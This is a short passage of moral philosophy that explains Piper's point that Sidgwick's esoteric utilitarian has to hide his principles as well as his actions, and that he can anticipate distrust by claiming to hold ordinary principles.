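As Piper explains, this requires the utilitarian to hide his principles as well as his actions. If his neighbours know that he always does whatever he thinks will do the most good, they can work out when he is likely to make an exception for himself. He therefore has to conceal his principles or avoid relationships close enough for others to discover them. People who understand this have a reason to distrust anyone who won't explain his principles, but Sidgwick's utilitarian can foresee their distrust and claim to hold ordinary principles.
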